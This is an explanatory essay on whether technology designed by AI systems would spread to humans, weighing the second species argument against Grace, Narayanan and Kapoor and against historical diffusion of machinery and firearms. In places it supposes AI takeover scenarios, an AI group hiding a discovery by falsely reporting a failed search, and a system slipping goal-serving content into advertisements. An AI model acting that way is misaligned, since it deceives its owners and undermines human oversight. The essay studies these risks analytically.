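# Would technology made by AI systems stay accessible to humans?

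## What would it mean for AI-made technology to be accessible to humans?

AI-made technology means discoveries, designs and tools that come mainly from AI systems, not the AI systems themselves. Examples could include a battery, a drug, a mathematical proof or a method for breaking into computers. Whether people could use such technology, and which people, is a question about diffusion, the spread of a technology from the group that first has it to other groups. Technologies diffuse through trade, copying, leaks, spying and independent invention. Sometimes a group tries to prevent this by withholding a technology, deliberately keeping it from another group that wants it. Historically, most tools have spread to their inventors' neighbours and rivals, but a few, above all nuclear weapons, have stayed with very few groups for decades.

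Whether humans can access AI-made technology would affect their health and wealth. It also matters to a well-known argument that advanced AI would be dangerous, because that argument depends on an assumption about access that short versions of it leave out.

### The second species argument

Where people want land that other animals live on, people usually get it. A common explanation is that humans think and cooperate better than other animals do, and the second species argument carries this explanation over to machines. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave the argument its name. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set it out in four steps:

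1. Humans dominate other species mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. If another "species" appeared with abilities superior to those of humans, it would come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. In Campanella's (2024) account, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the human line around ten million years ago. Humans then evolved bigger brains and took over the world, while gorillas stayed at the same biological and technological level.

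The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith finds the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate. Humans also control much of the process that produces AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The word "abilities" is ambiguous too. In *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, AI Impacts, a research group that collects and tests arguments about the future of AI, gives the example of a calculator, which is better than every human at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone.

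Gorillas fare badly against humans partly because they cannot use human technology, such as rifles, fences and logging permits, even when nobody hides it from them. Humans would be in the same position with AI systems only if AI systems had powers that humans could not also use. If an AI system designs a better aircraft that any air force can buy, the aircraft may change the balance between air forces, but it does not by itself give AI systems an advantage over people.

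Ngo comes close to stating this premise. In the chapter on control in *AGI safety from first principles*, he argues that greater intelligence alone does not amount to control, since a modern human dropped into the stone age with nothing but modern knowledge could probably not take over that world. But he thinks it very likely that some future technologies "would provide a decisive strategic advantage if possessed only by a single actor". The advantage he describes depends on no one else having the technology. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, disputes the argument near this point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where she expects moderately superhuman AI systems to add to a stock of technology that humans share.

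Access to technology also affects how well humans could compete with AI systems. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* argues that, to judge whether AI systems would win, we should compare them with humans equipped with the best available technology, including other AI systems. Carlsmith likewise warns that a system could far outperform the best individual workers and still fall short of the best human organisations with the best tools. Both points assume that humans have those tools. If the best tools are AI-made and humans cannot get them, the human position becomes closer to that of gorillas competing with humans.

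Even full access to AI-made technology would remove only part of the worry. Ngo says intelligence brings power in two ways, through inventing new technology and through coordinating on a large scale. Spreading the technology to humans would address the first but do little about the second. He also describes two kinds of disaster. In one, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a single AI system makes breakthroughs largely apart from the wider economy and uses them to seize control. In the other, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems gradually gain control of companies and institutions until people could no longer recover if the systems failed together. The second kind doesn't require any secret invention, so humans could own all the technology involved and still lose their influence because they had become less competitive at the work that matters.

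### Access to the system, access to the product

The public can have access to what an AI system produces without having access to the system itself, and vice versa, though people often confuse the two kinds of access. A company might let nobody outside the company use its best model and still publish every result the model produces. Another might release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, and a customer might use that model to make a discovery and keep it secret.

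Having the system is more useful in one respect, because the holder can ask it new questions. The holder also has a fair chance of finding the locked-up discovery independently. But the customer who locked it up may have used a year of laboratory time and a great deal of computing power to get the result, and other people with the same model may have neither. A developer can also be open about some things and not others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and argues that these have different consequences.

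### Using, making and understanding

Access means being able to use a technology, but most of the disputes require a more specific definition. Suppose an AI system has designed a drug for kidney disease.

A patient who can get the tablets and swallow one each morning can use the drug without understanding its chemistry, and in that sense she has access to it. But she needs a supplier to keep providing it at a price that she or her insurer can pay.

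Suppose a factory in another country wants to make the drug. Its chemists buy a packet, analyse a tablet and work out the structure of the molecule. They may then produce it within months, or they may fail because one step of the synthesis works only under conditions that the original plant found through long trial and error, or needs an enzyme that a single firm grows and will not sell. Patients' access to the drug is therefore separate from the factory's ability to make it. The difference is hardly noticeable while trade is friendly, but it becomes clear if the supplier stops shipping.

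The chemist who is supposed to explain the drug may know the position of every atom and have no idea why the molecule protects kidneys, or why the AI system picked it over thousands of similar ones. This would not be entirely new. Grace and Young note that people sometimes develop medicines without fully understanding how they act, and so proceed cautiously, with clinical trials. They also mention, as an objection to one of their own ten arguments, that people have long built biological products into technology and improved them without deeply understanding the mechanisms. A trial can establish that a drug works and is tolerably safe even when no one can yet explain how it works.

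So people can still have the drug without understanding it, but they are dependent in a different way. If the drug fails in a tenth of patients, manufacturers who can make it but don't understand how it works must search for a variant more or less blindly, or go back to the AI system and ask. A chemist who understands it could look for a substitute, even one that avoids the unobtainable enzyme. Understanding also helps people check that the drug is safe. A two-year trial will miss a harm that appears after fifteen years, but a person who knows the mechanism has at least some chance of predicting it.

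### Who might lack access, and to whom

The kidney drug could fail to reach people in three quite different relations.

One group of humans could deny another access to AI-made technology. For example, a government whose firms make an AI-designed drug could forbid its export to a rival state. The AI system's part ended with the design, so the rest of the case resembles any other export ban.

Access can also be unequal between the owners of AI systems and everyone else. The company that ran the system could set a price that few can afford, or keep the design unpublished while it files patents on a whole class of related molecules. This can happen within a single country, or even a single city. Bostrom suggests that openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI.

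The remaining relation is between humans and an AI group, meaning a set of AI systems acting together for goals that their human owners did not give them. Such a group might find the drug and report that the search had failed. The owners would then lack access like everyone else, and they might not know that the drug existed. Someone facing an export ban or a high price can at least buy on the black market, copy a sample, hire away an engineer or fund a rival project, but most of these remedies require knowing that the technology exists.

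The evidence also differs. Centuries of human rivalry are direct evidence about withholding by people, including people who control AI systems. They are evidence about withholding by an AI group only by analogy, and the analogy may be poor. The two cases may also overlap. One reader, commenting under the control chapter of *AGI safety from first principles*, asks where the "us" in "us versus the AI" is supposed to come from, and expects humans to enlist AI systems as allies against other humans. In such a conflict, a foreign government or its AI systems might withhold a technology from a country, or both might do so for different reasons.

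Access can also fail without anyone withholding the technology. A hospital may lack the refrigerators that a drug requires, and a country may lack the chemists. Gorillas likewise lack access to human technology because they are incapable of using it. The second species argument's comparison of humans to gorillas is therefore a better guide to technology that humans would be incapable of using than to technology that somebody refuses to hand over.

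### Why knowledge travels more easily than factories

The formula for the drug fits in an email, and copying it costs almost nothing. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists call such goods non-rival, and Bostrom applies the term to software and to knowledge about algorithms. Ideas also spread when people change jobs, and Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns between firms as an important way that AI research spreads. Someone who wants to keep a formula secret has to prevent every leak, because a single one is enough for others to copy it.

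But a factory needs more than a formula. Bostrom says that free software benefits people who have the hardware and skill to use it, and the same is true of freely available formulas. Materials and machines are rival goods, so two plants can't share one reactor vessel, and somebody has to build the second. When an input is scarce and few can supply it, it becomes a chokepoint, which means that whoever holds it can limit who makes the technology. Enriched uranium is a chokepoint for nuclear weapons, and advanced chips are one for AI. Chokepoints can hinder AI systems as well as help them. The factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars each, and Carlsmith lists this among the obstacles that an AI system seeking power would face.

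Technology can also be hard to access because it depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and from other practitioners, and that written instructions do not convey. A plant operator, for example, may be able to tell from a mixture's colour that a batch is about to spoil, but be unable to write down how. Some knowledge is built into equipment. Grace observes in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a factory lets its owner profit from the thinking of the people who built it, though the owner may not have that thinking in explicit form. Someone who steals only the documents gets neither kind of knowledge. It is hard to say in advance whether AI-made technology would involve much tacit knowledge. An AI system that designs a process might write out every step in more detail than a human engineer would bother to, or it might rely on judgements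 that it cannot put into words.

For these reasons, followers usually get a technology later than the leader. The lag is the time between when the leader first has a technology and when a follower has an equivalent one. Bostrom argues that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even when the idea is public and no law protects it. Even a short lead can be profitable, because someone who knows before others that a new technology works can trade on that knowledge in financial markets.

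A given lag matters more when the technology is improving faster. Suppose that some measure of performance doubles every *T* months and that the follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). With a lag of six months and a doubling time of twelve, the leader's technology is about 1.4 times as good. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lag makes it eight times as good. Carlsmith similarly argues that when capabilities escalate quickly, a smaller lead in calendar time may confer a larger absolute advantage. Technology could therefore spread as quickly as it ever has, or somewhat more quickly, and still leave followers further behind. This calculation assumes steady doubling, which would be the wrong assumption for a drug that either cures the disease or does not.

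### When wide access is dangerous

Some restrictions on access are desirable. The chemical knowledge that helps people make a kidney drug can also help them make a poison, and few people would want the recipe for a very effective poison to spread. Bostrom writes that open-sourcing the code for autonomous weapons seems undesirable and that he has heard nobody call for it, though he broadly favors openness in the short term.

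In some accounts, wide access could lead to catastrophe. Grace and Young include a "catastrophic tools" argument that AI will speed up the development of harmful non-AI technologies and widen access to them. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* has a related entry on technologies that might give small groups extreme destructive power without giving anyone else a defence. The list also notes that large projects have so far needed many people's labour, which hampers any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. AI systems could supply that labour instead.

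These arguments are open to doubt. As Grace and Young acknowledge, the existence of a catastrophic weapon does not make its use likely, and weapons bad enough to threaten everyone may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI. Still, the arguments count against the hope that diffusion would protect humans from domination by AI systems. Leaks and copying could deprive an AI group of a monopoly on a decisive invention. But a leaked design is available to anyone who finds it, so leaks and copying could also cause proliferation, the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to actors that did not have it.

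## Why might technology made by AI systems spread to humans?

Copying and leaks matter when somebody is trying to keep a technology secret. But Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI systems and their owners would usually have little reason to try. In her view, an AI system somewhat cleverer than the cleverest human would be in much the same position as a brilliant employee. It would contribute to its society's technology and have hardly any of its own.

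### The shared stock

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may need most of a day to fetch water, while Bob can have drinks from another continent delivered to his door. Bob's advantages come mostly from other people's intelligence. People shared and preserved their small discoveries, and Bob inherited a shared stock of knowledge and tools that anyone in his society can learn, buy or copy. He also benefits from coordination through banks and the internet, on a scale that Alice never saw.

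Within one society, greater intelligence gets a person a larger share of the available technology, but not better technology. Someone twice as clever as anybody else alive would still use the same phones and antibiotics as her neighbours. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The extra income is an advantage, but it doesn't buy technology that others lack.

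Grace then considers how much one mind can add. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the legendary mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system a little better than von Neumann might save a research programme a lot of effort, but we shouldn't expect it to invent superior weapons by itself. She thinks people who expect this are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand, because they are comparing a single mind with a whole society.

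Most people sell their labour and buy what they need, and very few households try to develop private technology to rival everyone else's. Grace sees no reason for moderately superhuman AI systems to behave differently, so she expects their intellectual work to be sold and many different actors to use it. The proceeds would go to the systems' human owners, since nobody needs to pay an AI system to motivate it. A system would therefore end up without a secret technology or a fortune, though it might gain a little influence through its work. Grace gives the example of a system that writes advertisements and slips in material that furthers its own goals.

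This argument rests on how human economies work, not on evidence of how AI systems have behaved. It gives more support to the claim that technology would spread to humans than to the claim that humans would be safe. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing the shared stock of technology and at coordinating with one another, so they might compete very well even against humans who had all the same technology.

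### Humans with the latest tools

Grace's second argument is that an AI system's advantage over people depends on what tools those people have. An AI system that makes pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but it might be hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use the image generators that had just appeared. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the most advanced AI agents, the agents may never have an overwhelming advantage at the tasks that matter most.

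She argues that a smaller gap would slow any loss of human control, making it easier to counter with other measures, such as subsidies for human involvement. She doesn't claim that humans with tools would win.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI, and not because of our biology. Advances in AI can therefore improve both sides of a contest between humans and AI systems. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, it would show that humans with tools can fall behind even in areas that the argument's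 supporters picked as favourable to humans.

### Growth spread over many parties

Vinding (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* by looking at what it takes to turn ideas into power. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. People might then improve the machines more quickly, but Vinding says most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. That leaves room for their efficiency to double 1.3 to 2.7 times. Beyond that, people would have to build more machines, using the machines and energy that already exist.

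Many people and firms run those machines together, and Vinding finds it very hard to imagine a single agent taking control of them. He also thinks that stories of sudden breakthroughs leave out most of the work. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play superhuman chess in under a day, but it ran on hardware that had taken decades to develop. It was also less dominant than its reputation suggests, winning 28 of a hundred games against the chess program Stockfish and drawing the other 72.

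The efficiency figures are a good reason to doubt that anyone could quickly build a different industrial base through cleverness alone. They are less relevant to a single decisive invention. We can't infer from the limits on engines how much better a vaccine or a method for breaking into computers could be.

Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that AI systems improving themselves comes down to advancing the whole economy, in which nearly all humans and machines already take part. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the growth rate of the world economy is likely to rise sharply again, as it has before. Vinding is more sceptical because of recent trends in economic growth and hardware. But even if Hanson is right, the world economy as a whole would be speeding up, which is different from one laboratory growing while everyone else stands still.

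In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain in more detail why progress would involve many parties. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them and the spread of their use, and they find limits on the speed of each stage. For example, factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

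Experience with one stage also feeds back into the others. Self-driving cars needed better technology before they could drive in more realistic conditions, and they needed data from those conditions before the technology could improve. This took over two decades, whereas AlphaZero needed only hours because it could play against itself. Much of what organisations know is also tacit, so developers have to learn it sector by sector. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts this gradual process with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory.

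If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a laboratory would find it hard to get far ahead in private. To learn what works in hospitals and factories, it would have to put its products there, and other people would then have them. A laboratory could more easily get ahead in private in fields where it can test ideas without the outside world. Games are the clearest example, and mathematics and some kinds of software may be similar.

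The same essay is also a reason not to equate access with use. Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" to mean growth in actual use, so a product that everyone can get but few have learned to work with has not yet diffused. They cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out the opposing case that AI is spreading unusually fast. ChatGPT, for instance, reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these were mostly curious early users, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million a year later. Both sides accept that a developer can offer new software to the public almost at once, but they disagree about how soon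 people do anything important with it.

### What has to be true

For AI-made technology to reach humans in the way Grace describes, four conditions have to hold:

- Humans own the AI systems.
- The owners sell what the systems produce.
- People can use comparable AI systems as tools.
- The AI systems are only moderately better than people.

Human ownership is the safest assumption for current systems, but it doesn't ensure that everyone has access to what those systems make, because an owner can earn income from a discovery that other people can't afford. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores the possibility that human-level AI would radically concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. The shared stock of technology might still be for sale in such a world, but many people would have little money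 to buy it, so only some humans would have access.

The assumption about selling is weaker. Grace's comparison with a household works because a household is too small to build a rival stock of technology. A large company or a government could build one, and both keep some of their discoveries to themselves. The Manhattan Project illustrates her point about scale, but the United States didn't sell the atomic bombs it produced. When an invention is worth more to its owner as a secret than as a product, ordinary commercial motives give us no reason to expect it to spread. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has modelled when hoarding is advantageous. Selling a product also doesn't necessarily transfer the knowledge behind it. Patients who buy the kidney drug, for example, don't learn how to make it. Grace's argument is therefore a better reason to expect that people will be able to use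 AI-made technology than that they will be able to make or understand it.

Governments may also intervene in the sale. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, discusses whether AI is a normal technology like electricity or the car. He accepts that its effects on jobs have been gradual, but thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions would cause only a short delay, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. They give no measurement for that figure. The figure also describes the gap between AI systems, and a discovery that a company makes with its system could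 stay secret for much longer.

In all these cases where the assumptions about ownership and selling fail, humans withhold technology from other humans. The assumption about selling would also fail if a group of AI systems chose not to share its technology, because the group's owners would have nothing to sell.

### AI systems as tools

The hope that people will be able to use the abilities of AI systems as tools has some precedent. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and many are free. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders adopted these programs too, and had an advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But the wider history of computer security was rougher. When attacks over the internet were new, fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

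People may not always be able to get an AI agent's abilities in the form of a tool. Grace names three advantages that an agent could have over a person with a tool. First, there may be no equivalent tool, if training a sufficiently capable system always produces an agent. Second, an agent has access to the final goal at every step, while a tool that handles one part of a problem does not. Third, using one's own ability is smoother than operating a separate device. Someone who can multiply in her head will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator. Grace expects this last advantage to matter mainly for quick, small tasks, since fetching the calculator is worth the trouble for a large financial decision.

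A less hopeful commenter under Grace's essay argues that if AI systems are better than people, two AI systems working together will beat a person working with one, and will also communicate faster, leaving the person as a "third wheel". The objection is strong where speed matters and where people add nothing that the second system lacks. It is weaker where the task depends on legal authority or other people's trust, which Grace thinks AI systems may lack.

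Having a tool doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a randomised trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence of how useful current tools are, but it is better evidence that people can misjudge how much a new tool helps them.

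### How much better than people?

Grace limits her argument to systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". She says a set of AI systems could make great progress if together they were more capable than a large number of people. Her limit therefore applies to the number of systems as well as the ability of each. She thinks AI systems with a total ability slightly above von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, but systems with the ability of a million modern civilisations probably could.

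If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* describes a much less moderate case, in which machines think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep, copy themselves and exchange experiences. It adds that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Against machines that fast, Grace's factor of a hundred thousand offers little reassurance. If the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people three years, as in her example, it required 300,000 person-years. One mind working ten thousand times as fast as a person would need thirty years to do that much work, and a hundred copies would need less than four months.

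The calculation exaggerates because it treats all the work as thinking. Much of the project's labour went into building and running plants, and thinking faster does not make concrete set sooner. Vinding's point about physical machinery applies to bombs and power stations, but hardly at all to discoveries that consist only of information.

Grace also notes an exception that doesn't depend on speed or numbers. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. Even a hundred thousand people who can each solve a nine still can't solve a ten. The first AI system to solve a ten would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it could do something that all of humanity could not. In fields like this, a moderately superior system could produce something people don't have and could not soon reproduce. Their access to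 it would depend on whether the system or its owner shared it.

### A threshold that moves

Critics of Grace's essay reply more generally that developers will not stop at moderately superior systems. People want things that are very hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease, and they will build AI systems capable of achieving them. Competition makes other goals harder over time. For example, an election is harder to win against a party that uses a powerful AI system to place advertisements. If there is some level of ability at which AI systems could overpower humanity, developers will eventually pass it, so an argument about systems just above human level applies only to the period before then.

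One reply is that the level can rise. A system that could take over the world of 2022 might have no chance against a later world, where people have better tools, more experience of controlling AI systems, and other AI systems to help them. In the same way, no soldier today could hold even a small city alone, though the critics' reasoning implies that better weapons should eventually let one soldier conquer the world. A modern soldier is far more powerful than one with a sword, and the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with only 168 men. But everybody else's weapons have improved too, and a soldier who wants to seize power needs others to join him.

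However, the rejoinder assumes that technology spreads. Other people's weapons improved because weapons spread. Humans can keep raising the level of ability that a takeover requires only if they are already getting the new tools, which is what Grace's argument is meant to establish. They must also use the tools, and the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe puts defenders at a disadvantage. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change before causing harm, while a hospital that wants to protect itself may have to wait a long time.

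The critics answer that AI systems will probably improve faster than people learn to manage them. They also doubt that takeover is the only danger, since humans could lose influence gradually, as Christiano describes.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their case would survive faster technical progress, because the obstacles to deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems. But they concede in a note to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems builds a better one. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their work, argues that gradual effects at first wouldn't prove that AI is a normal technology.

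The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI systems would improve relative to how fast people could adopt them. Grace's argument is persuasive for AI systems that need customers and whose work people can use before much better systems arrive. It is less persuasive if a developer's private systems improve faster than everyone else can adopt the previous ones. There is also disagreement about whether AI systems would help people to keep one another in check or would cooperate against them. If they cooperated against people, the tools people were counting on might not work for them when it mattered.

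## How has technology spread between rival human groups?

Economists have found that countries usually took several decades to adopt the major inventions of the past two centuries. Governments made no serious attempt to keep most of these inventions from anyone, so when a rival got a technology thirty years late, we can't assume that secrecy caused the delay.

### How long adoption takes

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted new technologies on average 45 years after their invention. The study covered 166 countries and 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, cars, electricity and the internet.

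Records rarely show when a country adopted a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how its use grew. In their model, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If the tonnage of steam and motor ships is still climbing steeply in one country but has levelled off in another, the first country probably adopted them later. The 2008 draft of their paper, which put the average lag between invention and adoption at 47 years, estimates that the United States adopted these ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

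The method has weaknesses. Comin and Hobijn fitted the shape of the curve to American data and assumed that it held everywhere. They left out about a third of their cases because the estimated date was too imprecise to use or fell more than ten years before the technology's invention. They also measure delay from the invention, not from the leader's first use. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so by this measure even the United States was 25 years late. Argentina was 80 years behind the invention but only 55 years behind the United States, and the gap between countries is the one that matters for rivals.

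Newer inventions have spread faster. The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country fell by about 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Part of it may arise because Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than twenty years, so any country that would take forty years to adopt it is missing from the average.

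Studies of more technologies give similar overall figures. The average is 42 years for the 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) and 41 years for the 31 in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The table gives some of the second study's estimates. Its last column compares how much countries use a technology once they have adopted it.

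| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 76% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
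| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Solar power spread slowly for a recent invention, but Fink and colleagues start counting from a 1954 laboratory cell, long before solar panels were worth buying for most purposes.

Adoption did not bring equal use, and a country can count as having a technology even if most of its people go without it. Fink and colleagues put the average intensity of use in developing economies at 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones, although one of their regressions gives 44 per cent. The high figure for 4G overstates use because it counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person.

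Lags depended more on the technology than on the country. In the 2008 draft, differences between technologies account for 54 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18 per cent. Some of the 54 per cent reflects the date of invention, but technologies also differ in the infrastructure they need. Railways need track and stations, while a personal computer needs only a desk and a socket. If AI-made technology follows the same pattern, new software might reach other countries within a few years and a new kind of power station might take decades, even if nobody withheld either.

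### Britain's ban on exporting machines and artisans

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to keep its new machinery and the people who understood it in the country. Parliament had been passing laws for this purpose since 1695. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, lists the penalties. Anyone who enticed a skilled worker abroad faced a fine of £500 and a year in prison, or £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. Exporting tools for the wool or silk trade carried a fine of £200 and the loss of the tools. Artisans who stayed abroad after an official warning could lose their property in Britain and their right to inherit. Later acts extended the export ban to machinery for cotton, iron and steel, and to any models or plans of it.

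Foreign governments and firms paid people to break these laws. John Holker, an exile born near Manchester, spent decades acquiring samples and tools for the French government and persuading experienced English workmen to move to France, according to *On Early Technology Transfer* by ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites.

The best-known emigrant was Samuel Slater, who learned cotton spinning as an apprentice in Derbyshire. He memorised the machines in minute detail, according to American Heritage's *Technology Transfer*, so he carried no drawings for customs officers to find. He sailed in September 1789, listed as a farm labourer. To build a mill, he also needed money from the Rhode Island firm of Almy and Brown and help from skilled artisans, according to Lehigh University's *Samuel Slater*. In 1793 they opened the first successful cotton mill in the United States.

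The historian David Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), he concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. His notes include a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools. When the American customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England, he answered with a line of satirical verse to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it. They laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down. Britain could expect no help from such officials, because their country gained from every artisan who arrived.

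Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery. Joseph Hume, a member of Parliament who campaigned to repeal them, told the Commons in 1825 that smugglers were already exporting machinery of all kinds, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In an earlier debate, he reported customs officers' testimony that they found it very hard to tell permitted machines from prohibited ones. Another member pointed out in 1826 that nobody was sure whether the law covered a machine exported in parts.

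William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, tried to work out a rule for machine exports. He allowed bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material and refused modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity. In the 1826 debate Henry Warburton objected that nine-tenths of British machinery was already open to all of Europe, and that encyclopaedias printed designs for anyone to copy. Robert Peel replied that engineers had improved the machines since the encyclopaedia in question came out in 1821. If Peel was right, the ban could still have protected a lead of a few years in the newest machines, even after the older designs had become known abroad.

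Most of these speakers were arguing for or against repeal, so their claims about smuggling aren't neutral. There is also some evidence that the restrictions on people worked. According to the American Economic Association's (2017) account of research on the French cotton industry, Britain kept most of its engineers and skilled workers from emigrating, and France struggled to keep up despite its spies. During Napoleon's blockade of British trade, French mills, especially in the north, developed the know-how to become competitive, even though Britain's ban was in force throughout. Their earlier weakness may have come as much from cheap British cloth, which gave them little chance to practise, as from a shortage of British engineers.

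Parliament freed the export of machinery in 1843, but this helped some countries much sooner than others, because a country that could buy the machines could not necessarily run an industry with them. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that foreign buyers often needed experienced engineers as well as machines and designs. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) found that, in the late nineteenth century, countries and colonies moved towards the industries that gained most from the new technology only if they had access to written technical knowledge. Japan made this shift only after its government had put vast amounts of technical knowledge into writing in Japanese.

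### Firearms

Selling a weapon is riskier than selling a spinning machine, because the buyer may use it against the seller. European colonies in North America often banned gun sales to Native Americans for this reason. In 1639 the Dutch colony of New Netherland made such sales punishable by death, but Dutch traders kept trading guns to the Mohawks for furs.

The historian David Silverman describes many cases like this in *Thundersticks* (2016). Dutch, English, French and Swedish colonists competed for furs and allies, so a colony that refused to sell guns could lose both to a less strict neighbour. Native nations understood this and kept several suppliers when they could. No colony could make a ban effective alone, though all of them might have been safer if every colony had obeyed the same ban.

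Nations that got guns late could suffer badly. The Wendat, whom the French called Hurons, depended on French traders, and the French mostly limited guns to converts to Christianity. The Mohawks and the other Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, got many more guns from the Dutch. By 1650 their attacks had driven the Wendat from their homeland. Guns were only part of the reason for the defeat, because epidemics had already killed a large part of the Wendat population.

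Native nations that had guns still depended on colonists for gunpowder and new weapons, although Native smiths learned to repair firearms. In King Philip's War of 1675–76, the Wampanoags and their allies fought the New England colonies and used guns very well. Silverman argues that they lost partly because they could no longer get enough powder and shot, especially after the Mohawks attacked them and cut them off from the market at Albany. The colonists could not take back the guns or the skill, but both were much less useful without these supplies.

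In New Zealand, Māori tribes on the northern coast got muskets first because European trading and whaling ships stopped there. Bas and Coe note in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) that once a ship had landed, nobody could prevent it from trading with the nearest tribe. The Europeans wanted goods that Māori had in abundance, so muskets were cheap.

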